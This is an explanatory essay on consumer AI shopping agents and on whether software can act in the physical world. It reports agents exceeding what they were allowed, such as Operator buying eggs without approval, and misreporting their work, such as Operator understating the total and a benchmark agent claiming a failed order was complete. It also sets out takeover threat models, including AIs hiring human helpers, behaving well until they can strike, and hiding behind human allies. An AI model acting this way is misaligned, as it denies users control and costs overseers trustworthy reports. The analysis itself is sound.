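# AI shopping agents and the objection that software cannot act in the physical world

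## Shopping agents and what they can order

A shopping agent is an AI system that chooses goods or services for a user and places the order. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered one to some of its subscribers in January 2025, and by December 2026 several companies had put such agents on ordinary people's phones, one of them for free. The user types a request, and the agent finds a shop and orders. As with any online order, a worker then takes the goods off a shelf or cooks the meal, and a courier delivers the order.

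Shopping agents are relevant to a long-running dispute in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. People who doubt the danger often say that an AI is only software and so cannot do much in the physical world. Whether a grocery delivery is evidence against this argument depends partly on what the agents can buy and how often their orders go through.

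### Models, agents and misalignment

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict the next fragment of a passage. They then train it further, on examples and graded attempts, until it follows instructions usefully. At that stage it is a chatbot, which can give someone a recipe for linguine with clams, but the person still has to buy the ingredients.

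To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a second program called a harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and current information, such as the contents of a web page. The model writes out a next step, such as clicking a particular button. The harness performs the click and sends back the resulting page, and the cycle repeats until the model writes that the job is finished. This can take many turns. In one run from *ClawBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday online tasks, the agent put a Big Mac in the cart at turn 74, added chicken nuggets at turn 92 and reached the checkout page at turn 128.

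An agent is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. An agent that misreads a menu and books too expensive a restaurant was still trying to do what the user wanted. A misaligned agent might read the menu correctly and book the restaurant for a purpose of its own, for example because its training had rewarded high spending. A single odd purchase is seldom enough to tell whether an agent made a mistake or is misaligned. Misalignment can happen because developers shape an agent's goals by rewarding results during training rather than by writing the goals out, and the tendencies that emerge may match their intentions only in situations like those in training.

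### Two ways of buying

Some agents use a shop's website as a person would. *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, a mid-2025 article from AARP, the American association for older people, describes a writer's test of OpenAI's Operator. The agent scrolled and clicked through websites in its own browser to look for a laptop, family flights and groceries. It reported that the supermarket was out of the requested ice cream and asked whether another brand of plant-based hot dog would do. The writer stopped each errand before payment. Shops don't have to cooperate with such an agent or even know about it, but web pages are designed for human eyes, and many sites use CAPTCHAs, small puzzles meant to keep programs out.

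An agent can also order without clicking buttons, through an interface that a merchant or payment company provides for software. It sends a structured request, with fields for the item, quantity, address and means of payment, and gets a structured reply. AARP reported that Visa and Mastercard were both building payment services of this sort in 2025. Current products often mix the methods. For example, Meta's agent, Muse, looks for goods in a browser and then pays through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe.

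*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) compared how agents performed on an ordinary site and on one designed for software to read. The agents succeeded in 74 of 150 runs on the ordinary site and 134 of 150 on the redesigned one. In many of the runs that fell short on the ordinary site, the agent got the answer broadly right but missed a detail or a constraint. The models included GPT-4.1, which is old by now, so the gap may well be narrower for the agents people use today. Still, part of the agents' apparent limitation comes from page design, which merchants can change.

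### From Operator to Dots

Operator appeared in January 2025 as a research preview for subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive consumer plan. The same day, the delivery company Instacart announced that Operator could fill a grocery cart from a sentence or two about an Italian-themed party. People still carried the groceries, and Instacart's *Ordering Groceries With an AI Agent, Like OpenAI's Operator* advertised more than 600,000 human shoppers, with one already at or near the store for over half of orders. Yash Kumar of OpenAI told AARP that Operator "fails miserably at a lot of things". In February 2025, it bought a Washington Post columnist a dozen eggs without the columnist's approval.

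In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into a feature called ChatGPT agent. The $20 plan allowed 40 messages a month. OpenAI said the agent would ask permission before buying anything.

OpenClaw, an open-source harness from outside the large companies, spread in early 2026. Anyone can download the code, connect a model to it and change it, including the parts that make the agent stop and check with the user. OpenClaw also soon became known for accidents. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and then posted about it deleting files from her Mac. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* mentioned the incident when Meta launched a rival.

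That rival, Muse, went on sale in the United States on September 8, 2026, with one free and two paid tiers. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, in effect a rented computer in Meta's data centres, and a separate system called Sentinel allows or blocks each action, or refers it to the user. The bigger change from Operator is that nobody has to watch the agent work. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and it makes suggestions that nobody requested, as The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* noted. One of Meta's promotional pictures showed the agent offering, unprompted, to order Halloween costumes.

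OpenAI responded later that month with Dots. They required a $100 plan at first, but on December 2 the company opened them to $20 subscribers worldwide (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each Dot has its own cloud computer and can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. In the United States it can also check out through ChatGPT Wallet, though the user approves every purchase (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). A Dot can also hold a standing assignment. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that finds a recently bought television selling for $300 less, looks up the store's price-match policy and, once the user agrees, starts a refund request.

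Many products that companies market as shopping AI leave the buying to the customer. Instacart's assistant, which began reaching millions of American customers in June 2026, builds a cart from a phrase like "easy weeknight dinners for four" or from a photo of a handwritten list, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders* (2026). Google's Universal Cart gathers products from several retailers and tracks their prices. Muse and Dots can complete the purchase, but Muse needs a person to approve a transaction before it goes through, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026). In daily use, the two kinds of product can therefore differ by a single tap on "approve", though it matters a good deal whether a person or the software makes that tap.

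### How many people use them

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). In November, the National Retail Federation, an American trade body, estimated that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend (NPR, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, 2026).

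Both figures show that a very large number of people have access to an agent, but they don't measure orders. The first includes people who open a Muse account to sort email, and the second could include people who ask a chatbot for gift ideas and then walk to a shop. The number of parcels that have arrived because an agent ordered them is probably much smaller.

### How often the orders succeed

The trade publication PYMNTS tested Muse in its first days on three errands: reordering six rolls of toilet paper from Amazon, getting a pizza from Domino's and booking a table through the reservation service Resy. Muse completed none of them. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* attributes the trouble to everything surrounding Muse's reasoning. The tester had to provide an Amazon login through a secure link before Muse could see past orders, and had to connect Gmail and Calendar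 separately, but the checkout still failed. Reordering the toilet paper by hand took less than 30 seconds.

Three errands in launch week are a small sample, and later testers fared somewhat better. In October Wright (2026), in *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel*, quickly and easily got a restaurant reservation in Manhattan through Muse, but the menu cost considerably more than the stated budget. Booking flights went worse. United Airlines prohibits bots on its site, so Muse handed the browser back to Wright, and the site then rejected Wright's own login from inside that browser. In mid-November Radochia (2026), in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, praised both agents for searching eBay listings and planning a drive to Florida with hotels within the budget. Radochia did not yet trust Muse to make the bookings, though, and instead used the links it supplied to the hotels'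 reservation pages. The agents did well at searching and planning, but the test provides little evidence about buying.

Many of these failures happen because companies block agents. Amazon banned Muse from its store in September, and Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. But Walmart partnered with Meta in late November so that Muse could shop there, as Tom's Guide reported in *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*. A single contract can remove this kind of obstacle without any improvement in the agent, and a company can also impose one suddenly, as Amazon did.

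Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, give larger samples. OpenAI's *LifeVal* has 169 tasks covering everyday chores such as grocery shopping, finding childcare and handling government paperwork. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scored 80.6%. Nearly all of that gain came with an intermediate model, GPT-5.6, which scored 80.0%. Outsiders cannot check the scores. A writer on a Korean developers' forum looked for the full task list and the grading method and found neither (*OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, 2026).

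The same model did worse on an outside test. *ShellBench* (2026), from the foundation behind OpenClaw and several partners, gives agents 100 everyday jobs in a cluttered workspace of emails, receipts and outdated records, some containing planted malicious instructions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra ranked first of twelve models and finished 62.5% of the tasks, while 15.7% of all the models' attempts failed at least one safety check. Most of the jobs are office chores and errands, so the figure is only a rough guide to shopping. Agents are also slow. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task. That is far too slow for someone watching the screen, but it hardly matters if the agent works overnight.

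*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) measured how often eight agents, built on models that anyone can download, ended up with exactly the right cart. Their success rates ranged from 30% to 57%. The errors included both missing and extra items. One model made few moves and tended to run out of turns, while another found more of what the shopper wanted than any other model but also added things the shopper hadn't asked for.

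Scores like these set a stricter standard than is needed to show that an agent can affect the physical world. In one task from *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a simulated customer wants a $62 set of candles, and the agent succeeds only if it also applies a discount code that appears on the cart page but not on the product page. An agent that overlooked the code would fail the task, but in a real shop a courier would still deliver the candles, as with any incorrect order that someone paid for.

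Other failures produce no delivery, though the agent may still report success. In the Big Mac run in *ClawBench*, the agent reported the order complete, but its final request to the restaurant's delivery site lacked the number that identifies the cart, so the restaurant never made the food.

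## The objection that software cannot act in the physical world

When a shopping agent's order goes through, a person delivers something to a door. Whether that counts against the idea that software can do no physical harm depends on why someone holds it. People often hold it for different reasons, and a delivery can undermine one of those reasons without affecting another.

### The argument in four premises

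Written out in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. To cause harm on a catastrophic scale, an AI would have to bring about physical effects, meaning changes in the material world outside the computers on which it runs.
2. Software has no body with which to bring them about.
3. So people or machines would have to produce the effects for it.
4. They would not do so.

If all four premises are true, an AI cannot cause a physical catastrophe, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which premise is false.

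The first two are hard to argue with. A stolen password or a forged video can do a lot of damage, but it kills no one until someone or something acts on it. As for bodies, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, states that "AI cannot physically hunt us."

The third premise covers machines because software already runs many of them, and a program can control a robot arm without persuading anyone. The research organisation RAND has warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving hostile AI systems. For now, a shopping agent relies mainly on shop workers, cooks and couriers, so in its case the argument depends almost entirely on the fourth premise.

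The objection can rest on any of three claims about why people would not do what a misaligned agent wanted. Suppose the agent wants a parcel carried across town. The no-means claim is that it has no way of getting anyone to carry the parcel. The detection claim is that the parcel will arrive, but people would notice and stop harmful requests before they added up to anything serious. The dependence claim is that even though many such requests might go unnoticed, the AI needs couriers, electricians and chip makers to go on working, and they could stop.

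It is easy to confuse the claim that software has no means of acting in the physical world with the claim that someone would notice if it did something harmful. A person might start with "it's only a chatbot" and then, when shown a pizza that the software ordered, say that somebody would surely notice if it ordered anything sinister. That person has replaced the first claim with the second. This may be reasonable, but the second claim needs its own evidence.

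### The no-means claim

The economics writer Noah Smith raised this objection a few months after ChatGPT came out, in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), published in his newsletter, Noahpinion. He was answering a published scenario in which AI systems steal millions from a bank, deceive a laboratory into making something dangerous and pay a stranger to release it. Smith replied that large language models (LLMs) could do almost none of this, and that they could not interface with a banking system "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do".

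Smith's reasons were good at the time. Language models did nothing until a person prompted them, and running one all day would have been expensive and produced only more text. Smith accepted that a model might persuade someone to do something terrible, but thought that such a plot would have to work without money.

Smith also argued that even if money did play a part, the sensible course is to secure the weapons, because some human zealot will sooner or later pay anyone willing to release one for money. This is fair advice about weapons, but it doesn't show that an AI lacks the means to hire people. If anything, it implies that an AI could pay them too.

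The weak point in Smith's argument about banks was the word "unless". Companies have since built and trained agents to do something similar. Muse and Dots can both pay at a checkout once the user approves the purchase. Neither is close to being able to rob a bank, but the plot Smith had in mind needed a bank only for money to pay people, and an agent that can pay at a checkout has access to some money, at least while the user's approval holds.

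Others had already argued that an AI would not need a body. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about advanced AI, described an AI that orders what it needs by email and pays or persuades an unsuspecting person to do the remaining manual work. He argued that a sufficiently capable AI could do at least this well and would probably find something better.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, addressed the question "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?" in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He wrote that AIs could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. He asked readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation on Earth using only an internet connection. He argued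 that if we would worry about them, we should also worry about a large number of AIs without bodies.

The people in this thought experiment have bodies, but on another planet, so they can act on Earth only through the network. If they still seem dangerous, then an AI isn't safe merely because it has no body within reach of us. The comparison assumes that Karnofsky's AIs can do anything a person working remotely can do, are hostile, cooperate with each other, and are about as numerous as we are. These are strong assumptions, and agents that lose track of a Big Mac don't meet them. But it would take much less than an invasion to refute the claim that software has no means of acting in the physical world, since a single inhabitant of the other planet with a working bank card could have a pizza sent to an address on Earth.

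A reader of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, argued that an AI could act in the physical world by hiring people. The reader could earn money at a remote job without meeting anyone and use it to hire people in cities the reader would never visit, and an AI could do the same. Forbidding AIs to spend money might stop this, but the reader expected "extreme economic pressure" against such a rule. The spread of shopping agents since then suggests that the reader was right about the pressure.

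Smith has since given up part of the argument. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (Noahpinion, 2026), Smith wrote that the earlier essay was probably right about the models of early 2023 and would have held up if it had referred only to chatbots. Smith's mistake was to think that language models could only talk to people. Computer code is also a language, and it is unusually easy to check whether code works. By 2026, models had learned to write it and to carry out long jobs with little supervision.

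Smith's new worries were mostly about machines, and ordering groceries played no part in this change of mind. Tractors, harvesters and food-processing equipment run on software, and Smith expects AI to write nearly all of it soon. An AI that disabled that software could starve people without hiring anybody. Smith did not rank this danger highest, partly because many companies make AI and people could probably use a different system to repair the damage. In the essay, Smith most feared a terrorist using AI to misuse automated biology laboratories, in which case a person intends the harm.

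Smith kept one part of the old view, that robots are still crude and AI will therefore need humans as "its agents in the physical world" for years to come. Smith meant this as reassurance about a robot uprising, and it supports the claim that AI depends on humans. But it also implies that AI can act in the physical world through humans.

### The detection claim

Smith made a second argument in his 2023 Noahpinion essay. He reasoned that wiping out humanity would have to be among the very first bad things that a rogue model talked people into. If it started with something smaller, such as getting people to bet all their money on GameStop shares, human organisations would hear about it and be on guard. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, had made the argument more bluntly in 2016. He asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and suggested that they would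 then turn the computers off. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote the remark in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and add that by 2023 Schmidt was himself worried about existential risk, chiefly from people who misuse AI.

Smith's version relies on bad news making people careful. The record with agents is mixed so far. Summer Yue's account of her mishap with an OpenClaw agent was still circulating when Meta launched Muse, and millions of people set up accounts anyway. But Meta also built Sentinel to check what Muse does. People who hear about misbehaving agents seem much more likely to want more checks on them than to give them up. Public awareness that misaligned agents might exist doesn't show that those checks would catch one.

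Lee made what is probably the best case that people would notice what an AI was doing in the physical world, in a comment at Understanding AI that answers Karnofsky directly. Lee imagined an AI that has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and wants an army. It would need factories, and almost anywhere in the developed world a large factory needs a permit. Local officials would want to meet the chief executive and ask what the factory is for. The recruits would work out what they were building, and some would report it. On a remote Pacific island the AI would have no neighbours, but it would first have to build a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the shipments. Small workshops scattered around the world might stay hidden, but Lee thought they could make only small arms, and a global war requires heavier equipment.

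Lee added that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not. His argument works best for projects that are big and strange. It is weaker where every step looks like ordinary business, as in an example from another reader of the newsletter. Workers in an Amazon warehouse take items off shelves and pack them as the computer directs. If a rogue AI got into that computer, it could send anything anywhere. The workers would be unwitting helpers, carrying out a step of a plan without knowing what the plan is. Lee called the example a good one, but had trouble seeing how it could lead to taking over the world.

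Both could be right. Warehouse workers may well pack anything that appears on their screens, and it may still be impossible to cause a catastrophe with what a warehouse stocks. Their exchange leaves open how much an AI could do with ordinary-looking requests before it had to make one that looked odd.

Richards and colleagues considered the possibility that an AI would manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommended the kind of training and software that already helps people spot phishing messages, which trick them into giving away passwords. That should help when a request looks suspicious, but even a well-trained recipient would have no reason to suspect an order for printer paper that is paid in full and addressed to an office.

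Cold Takes gives a different answer, based on timing. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war or a revolution, in which rebels mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and then start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance of winning together. AIs with the same patience would behave well for years while companies gave them more and more to do. Any property they needed would officially belong to human allies, which would make it hard for the authorities to see what was going on.

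In Smith's account, a rogue AI reveals itself early through some minor misdeed, while in Karnofsky's it waits. The two accounts differ on how a misaligned AI would behave, so facts about shops or couriers can't settle which is closer to the truth. Today's clumsy agents would probably be caught early, but the detection claim is meant to cover more capable ones too.

### The dependence claim

*Contra EY* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, replies to the sketch by Yudkowsky ("EY"). It grants that an AI might be far cleverer than all of us together, but argues that it would run on "motionless computers" and have to rely on "imperfect human hands" for a very long time. The post gives the example of a pencil, which requires people to fell trees, lay railways, mine graphite in Sri Lanka and bring rubber from Indonesia. It estimates that tens of millions of people have some part in this work.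 An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would have to replace all that labour, and much more, with machines. If it struck too soon and failed, people would turn against every computer capable of running it.

The post predicts that this would take at least 30 years. It bases the figure on the history of inventions, such as the 27 years from the start of the Wright brothers' work to the first mass-produced aeroplane, and the 36 from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine. Commenters objected that some old inventions took decades because few people were working on them, and that making a few special devices is far easier than setting up an industry. One doubted that humanity would have more than a year. The 30-year figure is best treated as a guess with some historical support. The post disputes only Yudkowsky's timeline. It expects that an AI could destroy humanity after spending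 those decades persuading people to hand over the supply chains.

Richards and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same dependence. AI systems cannot maintain themselves without human inputs, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep humans alive, much as we want to keep the plants that make our oxygen. They also expected full automation of the economy to take a long time, with each major step giving people a chance to intervene.

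The objection combines two arguments, and one can fail while the other holds. The first is that an AI would not harm people it needs, and the second is that people could refuse to work for it. An AI that didn't care about its own survival would have no reason to hold back to protect its electricity supply. *Contra EY* considers this case and answers that a reckless AI would have to either use methods that humans could already use without it or spend decades on research, again with human help. The first possibility is not very reassuring, because the AI would not need decades to invent a method that humans could already use.

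Human power is limited because enough people have to refuse in time. Swoboda and colleagues formalize the argument as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the economy, let it have access to weapons and fail to shut it down. They could intervene at each of these checkpoints.

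The paper gives reasons to doubt that the later checkpoints would hold. A superintelligence could copy itself to many places, or embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would do great harm. This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, since a mind that greatly exceeds ours at planning and persuasion can be expected to get around most plans for containing it. The reply has little bearing on an agent of ordinary ability. The paper's point about the earliest checkpoint does not assume superintelligence. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, none of the leading companies joined. The objection depends on people actually stepping in, and the checkpoint argument shows at most that they could.

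How many people would have to refuse depends partly on how many it takes to sustain today's AI systems. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR guessed tens of millions, and Lee did not dispute it. They differ much more about when AI will be able to maintain and expand itself without any human labour. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee's median estimate is 50.

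Cotra is mainly interested in how the number of workers an AI needs might shrink. If it needed tens of millions, a strike by a large share of them would be devastating. If it needed only a few thousand, it might find enough people who were willing to help or whom it could threaten. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low before robots take over the work entirely, because the awkward jobs are scattered across the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be there. He can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do, but he doesn't think people would put up with it, or at least hopes not. The claim that an AI would depend on human workers rests to a considerable degree on that hope.

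### What would refute each claim

The no-means claim denies that software can bring about any physical effect, so a single counterexample would refute it. For a purchase to count, the agent would have to choose the goods, place the order and pay without anyone's help or approval, and the goods would have to arrive. Operator's purchase of a dozen eggs without a columnist's approval is an obvious candidate. The agent need not be misaligned, because the claim is about what software can do. A purchase that the user approved with a tap is weaker evidence, because a defender of the claim can say that the user did the buying.

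The detection claim would be in doubt if an agent made a long series of requests that were plainly harmful when taken together, and the shops, banks and couriers involved either never questioned them or did so too late. A single order could not refute it. If an agent sends someone a dozen eggs, for example, the courier has nothing to detect. Testers could check the claim by using harmless stand-ins for the harmful requests and recording who questioned which order and when. A lack of reported cases is not reassuring, because a plan that nobody noticed would not have been reported.

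An AI that kept itself running and growing after people had stopped working for it would most decisively refute the dependence claim. No such AI exists, but the claim could fail well before one does. Workers might learn what they were working for and carry on because they needed the pay or were afraid. The AI might come to need so few people that a general refusal no longer mattered, or the harm might be complete before a refusal took effect.

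Cotra and Lee both named things to watch, such as the cost and reliability of humanoid robots. Cotra also wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production and count how many people it could lose without the AIs being affected. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), almost nobody is working on estimates of how hard particular technologies would be for advanced AI to build. An agent's grocery delivery doesn't help with any of this, though it slightly favours the dependence claim because the agent needed a person to carry the bag.

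## Whether placing an order counts as acting physically

Someone who believes that software cannot act in the physical world could say that, in the grocery delivery, the agent only sent a message and a person carried the bag. One way to judge this argument is to go through a single order and see who or what decided each part.

### A dozen eggs

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked Operator to "find" the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler described the result in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). To let Operator search, Fowler gave it an address and logged it in to grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

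Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on the site Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Four cartons would have met the minimum, at $23.96 before fees. Fowler told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. Fowler then walked away from the computer and, a few minutes later, got a credit card app alert about a purchase.

The eggs cost $13.19, more than double the price on Mercato. A $7.99 delivery charge, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for the bag brought the total to $31.43. Fees and the tip made up $18.24, or 58%, of that. Operator did decline an Instacart membership. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thought this was probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees.

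OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which required it to ask the user before any significant or irreversible action. The company was investigating why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler's case was not the only one. It had already begun tightening the confirmation rules and improving how Operator recognises when a situation is ambiguous and it should ask the user.

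Fowler chose the kind of goods, the quantity and the address. Operator's clicks determined the shop, the carton, the priority fee and the tip, and whether anything was ordered at all, although the tip may just have been the amount Instacart suggested. Instacart set its own fees, determined which eggs appeared on the page and offered the job to a worker. A shopper took a carton off a shelf, and a courier, who on Instacart is often the same person, left it on the doorstep. These workers could make small choices, such as which individual carton to pick up, and could presumably have turned the job down, but they didn't decide that Fowler should get eggs that day.

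### Acting through other people

Philosophers have tried to say when something a person gets done through others counts as that person's own doing. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, gives the example of a corporation whose lawyers file bankruptcy papers. We say that the corporation has filed for bankruptcy, even though its lawyers did the filing.

*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) sets strict conditions for acting by proxy. Both parties must be able to act intentionally, and one must have authorised the other to do something the first was entitled to do. A landlord can sell a house through an estate agent, for example. But on this account, someone who orders a killing has not killed by proxy, because nobody has the power to authorise a crime. These conditions may work well for deciding who is the author of an action, but they are much less useful for deciding what is dangerous,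 since the victim is dead whether or not the order was a valid authorisation.

A looser definition fits the objection better. A person or program acts through others when it sends an instruction, someone or something else carries it out, and the instruction's content determines at least part of what happens, such as which item arrives, when or where. This definition doesn't require the sender to intend the result or the helper to know the instruction's purpose.

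An easy way to apply the definition is to ask whether a different instruction would have had a different effect. If Operator had clicked on brown eggs, brown eggs would probably have arrived. This test keeps the definition from covering every cause of a delivery. For example, a snowstorm might lead people to order pizza, but it wouldn't count because it doesn't determine which toppings they choose.

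Much of the background for this way of thinking comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued in 1971 that all our actions are movements of our own bodies, which we describe in different ways according to what they cause. Suppose a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, the poison kills him without her doing anything more. Killing the king is therefore the same action as moving her hand, described by its result.

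Davidson's account seems to support the objection, because it begins every action with a bodily movement and software can't make one, but it also makes the body's share of most actions look very small. The queen's hand tips a vial, and a customer who orders eggs on a phone moves a thumb. Everything after that happens outside the body, and it can happen in the same way when a program sends the signal. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, also doubts that the body is a special starting point. A paralysed patient can try and fail to move an arm, much as anyone can try and fail to lift a weight that is too heavy, and the arm is as much a part of nature as the weight.

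Davidson also considered cases with a second person in the chain. If Jones deliberately gets Smith to shoot Clifford, we would not say that Jones shot Clifford, and people may disagree about whether Jones killed him. They disagree about which verb to use. Jones's conduct still helped bring about the death, even though Smith fired the shot.

### Agents in law

"Agent" has a narrower meaning in law than in computing. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that legal agency is a relationship of trust between two persons. Both agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent can then make contracts that bind the principal.

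An agent's authority includes what the agent could reasonably take the principal to want. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose boss wants a document to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, but doesn't say how. The assistant picks a $150 courier over others that charge $100 and $75. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because the job is urgent and the boss has set no spending limit. A human assistant in Operator's position would have had a much weaker claim to authority, because Fowler had asked it to find the cheapest eggs, and "find" does not ordinarily mean "buy".

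Operator, however, was not a legal agent. Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot consent to a relationship and has no fear of being sued, so the rules that discipline human agents do not work on it. They regard AI agents as tools. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, takes the same position. Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that it classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though it limits this to programs as they are "at present". Powell would like the law to recognise autonomous systems as persons.

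An instrumentality can do plenty of physical damage even if it cannot sign a contract. Powell mentions a Massachusetts case in which the instrumentality was a dog, used as a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery.

Contract law also gives effect to what software does without treating it as a person. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that can start a transaction without a person reviewing it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an AI agent's purchases can probably bind its user under this law. The Massachusetts version, in Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew of the programs' actions.

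Fowler might have been able to get out of the purchase under an exception for users who had no chance to prevent or correct an error, but the carton would still have been delivered to the doorstep.

### Did Operator buy the eggs?

The best reason to say that Operator acted is that nobody else seems to have decided to buy the eggs. Fowler only wanted a price, OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before buying, and the shopper was filling an existing order.

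Some philosophers would go further and call Operator an agent in the full sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard view defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally, and one school holds that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a thing whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour. List (2025) builds on this idea in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposing that we ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, whatever it is made of. Human beings are made of mindless cells, so having mindless parts doesn't show that a system isn't an agent.

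Operator passes this test for part of the episode. We can make sense of its behaviour by saying that it wanted eggs, noticed the minimum order and tried another shop. The purchase is harder to explain this way, because an agent that wanted to find the cheapest eggs had no reason to buy a carton at more than twice the best price it had seen. Perhaps it had come to treat getting eggs delivered as the goal, but Fowler could not tell why it bought them. An explanation that covers everything except the purchase gives us little basis for saying that Operator meant to buy the eggs.

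Lawyers have a similar argument about intent. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary, Gervais and Nay point out that courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, so courts could treat AI systems in the same way. This would make it easier to hold someone responsible, but it would not show that anything in Operator resembled a human intention.

On the other side, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or the kinds of agency that people attribute to them. It argues that even if a language model's words refer to things in the world, as one theory holds, the model need not mean anything by them. On this view, Operator could fill in an order that is about eggs without intending to buy any.

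Davidson's work suggests one could say that Fowler bought the eggs by accident. Davidson imagined a naval officer who presses a button to call a steward for tea, but the button fires a torpedo and sinks a battleship. Because the officer pressed the button intentionally and this caused the sinking, he sank the ship, though he did not intend to. Similarly, Fowler deliberately typed a request and logged Operator in, and this led to the purchase.

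This seems reasonable, and a bank may well see it this way, but it leaves out what Operator did between the request and the delivery, which is needed to explain why these eggs arrived. The officer's button always fires the torpedo, whereas the same request to Operator could have ended with a list of prices, as Fowler expected, or with a different carton from a different shop. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol* lists the AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional. A program assigned those labels, so they carry little authority, but the combination is sensible.

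### Subscriptions, printers and garlic

People leave much more to software in some orders than in others. The table compares Fowler's egg order with four others, the last of which comes from a story on an online forum about an agent running on OpenClaw.

| Order | Who or what selected the item | The time | The place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler's eggs | Operator, within the request for a dozen eggs | Operator | Fowler |
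| A subscription that ships monthly | The customer, at sign-up | The customer, by choosing the interval | The customer |
| A printer that reorders ink | The manufacturer, since few cartridges fit | The printer's software, when ink runs low | The owner, at sign-up |
| A phone order made from bed | The caller | The caller | The caller |
| The OpenClaw garlic | The user chose garlic, but a mix-up over units set the amount | The user's weekly routine | The user |

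Someone who orders a meal by phone from bed clearly affects the physical world, even though other people cook and deliver the food. The caller, unlike software, has a body and could get up, but the order doesn't depend on that, since a caller who was unable to get up would receive the same meal.

With a monthly subscription, the customer makes every choice in advance, and the software that releases the sixth parcel only repeats those choices. It makes more sense to say that the customer acted six months ago than that the software acts every month. Even so, parcels may keep arriving long after the customer has stopped wanting them, so a physical effect can continue when no one currently intends it.

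An AI agent can work on a similar schedule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that users can set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. If the task were to find and order the cheapest fruit, the deliveries would look like a subscription, but the agent would make a new selection each time.

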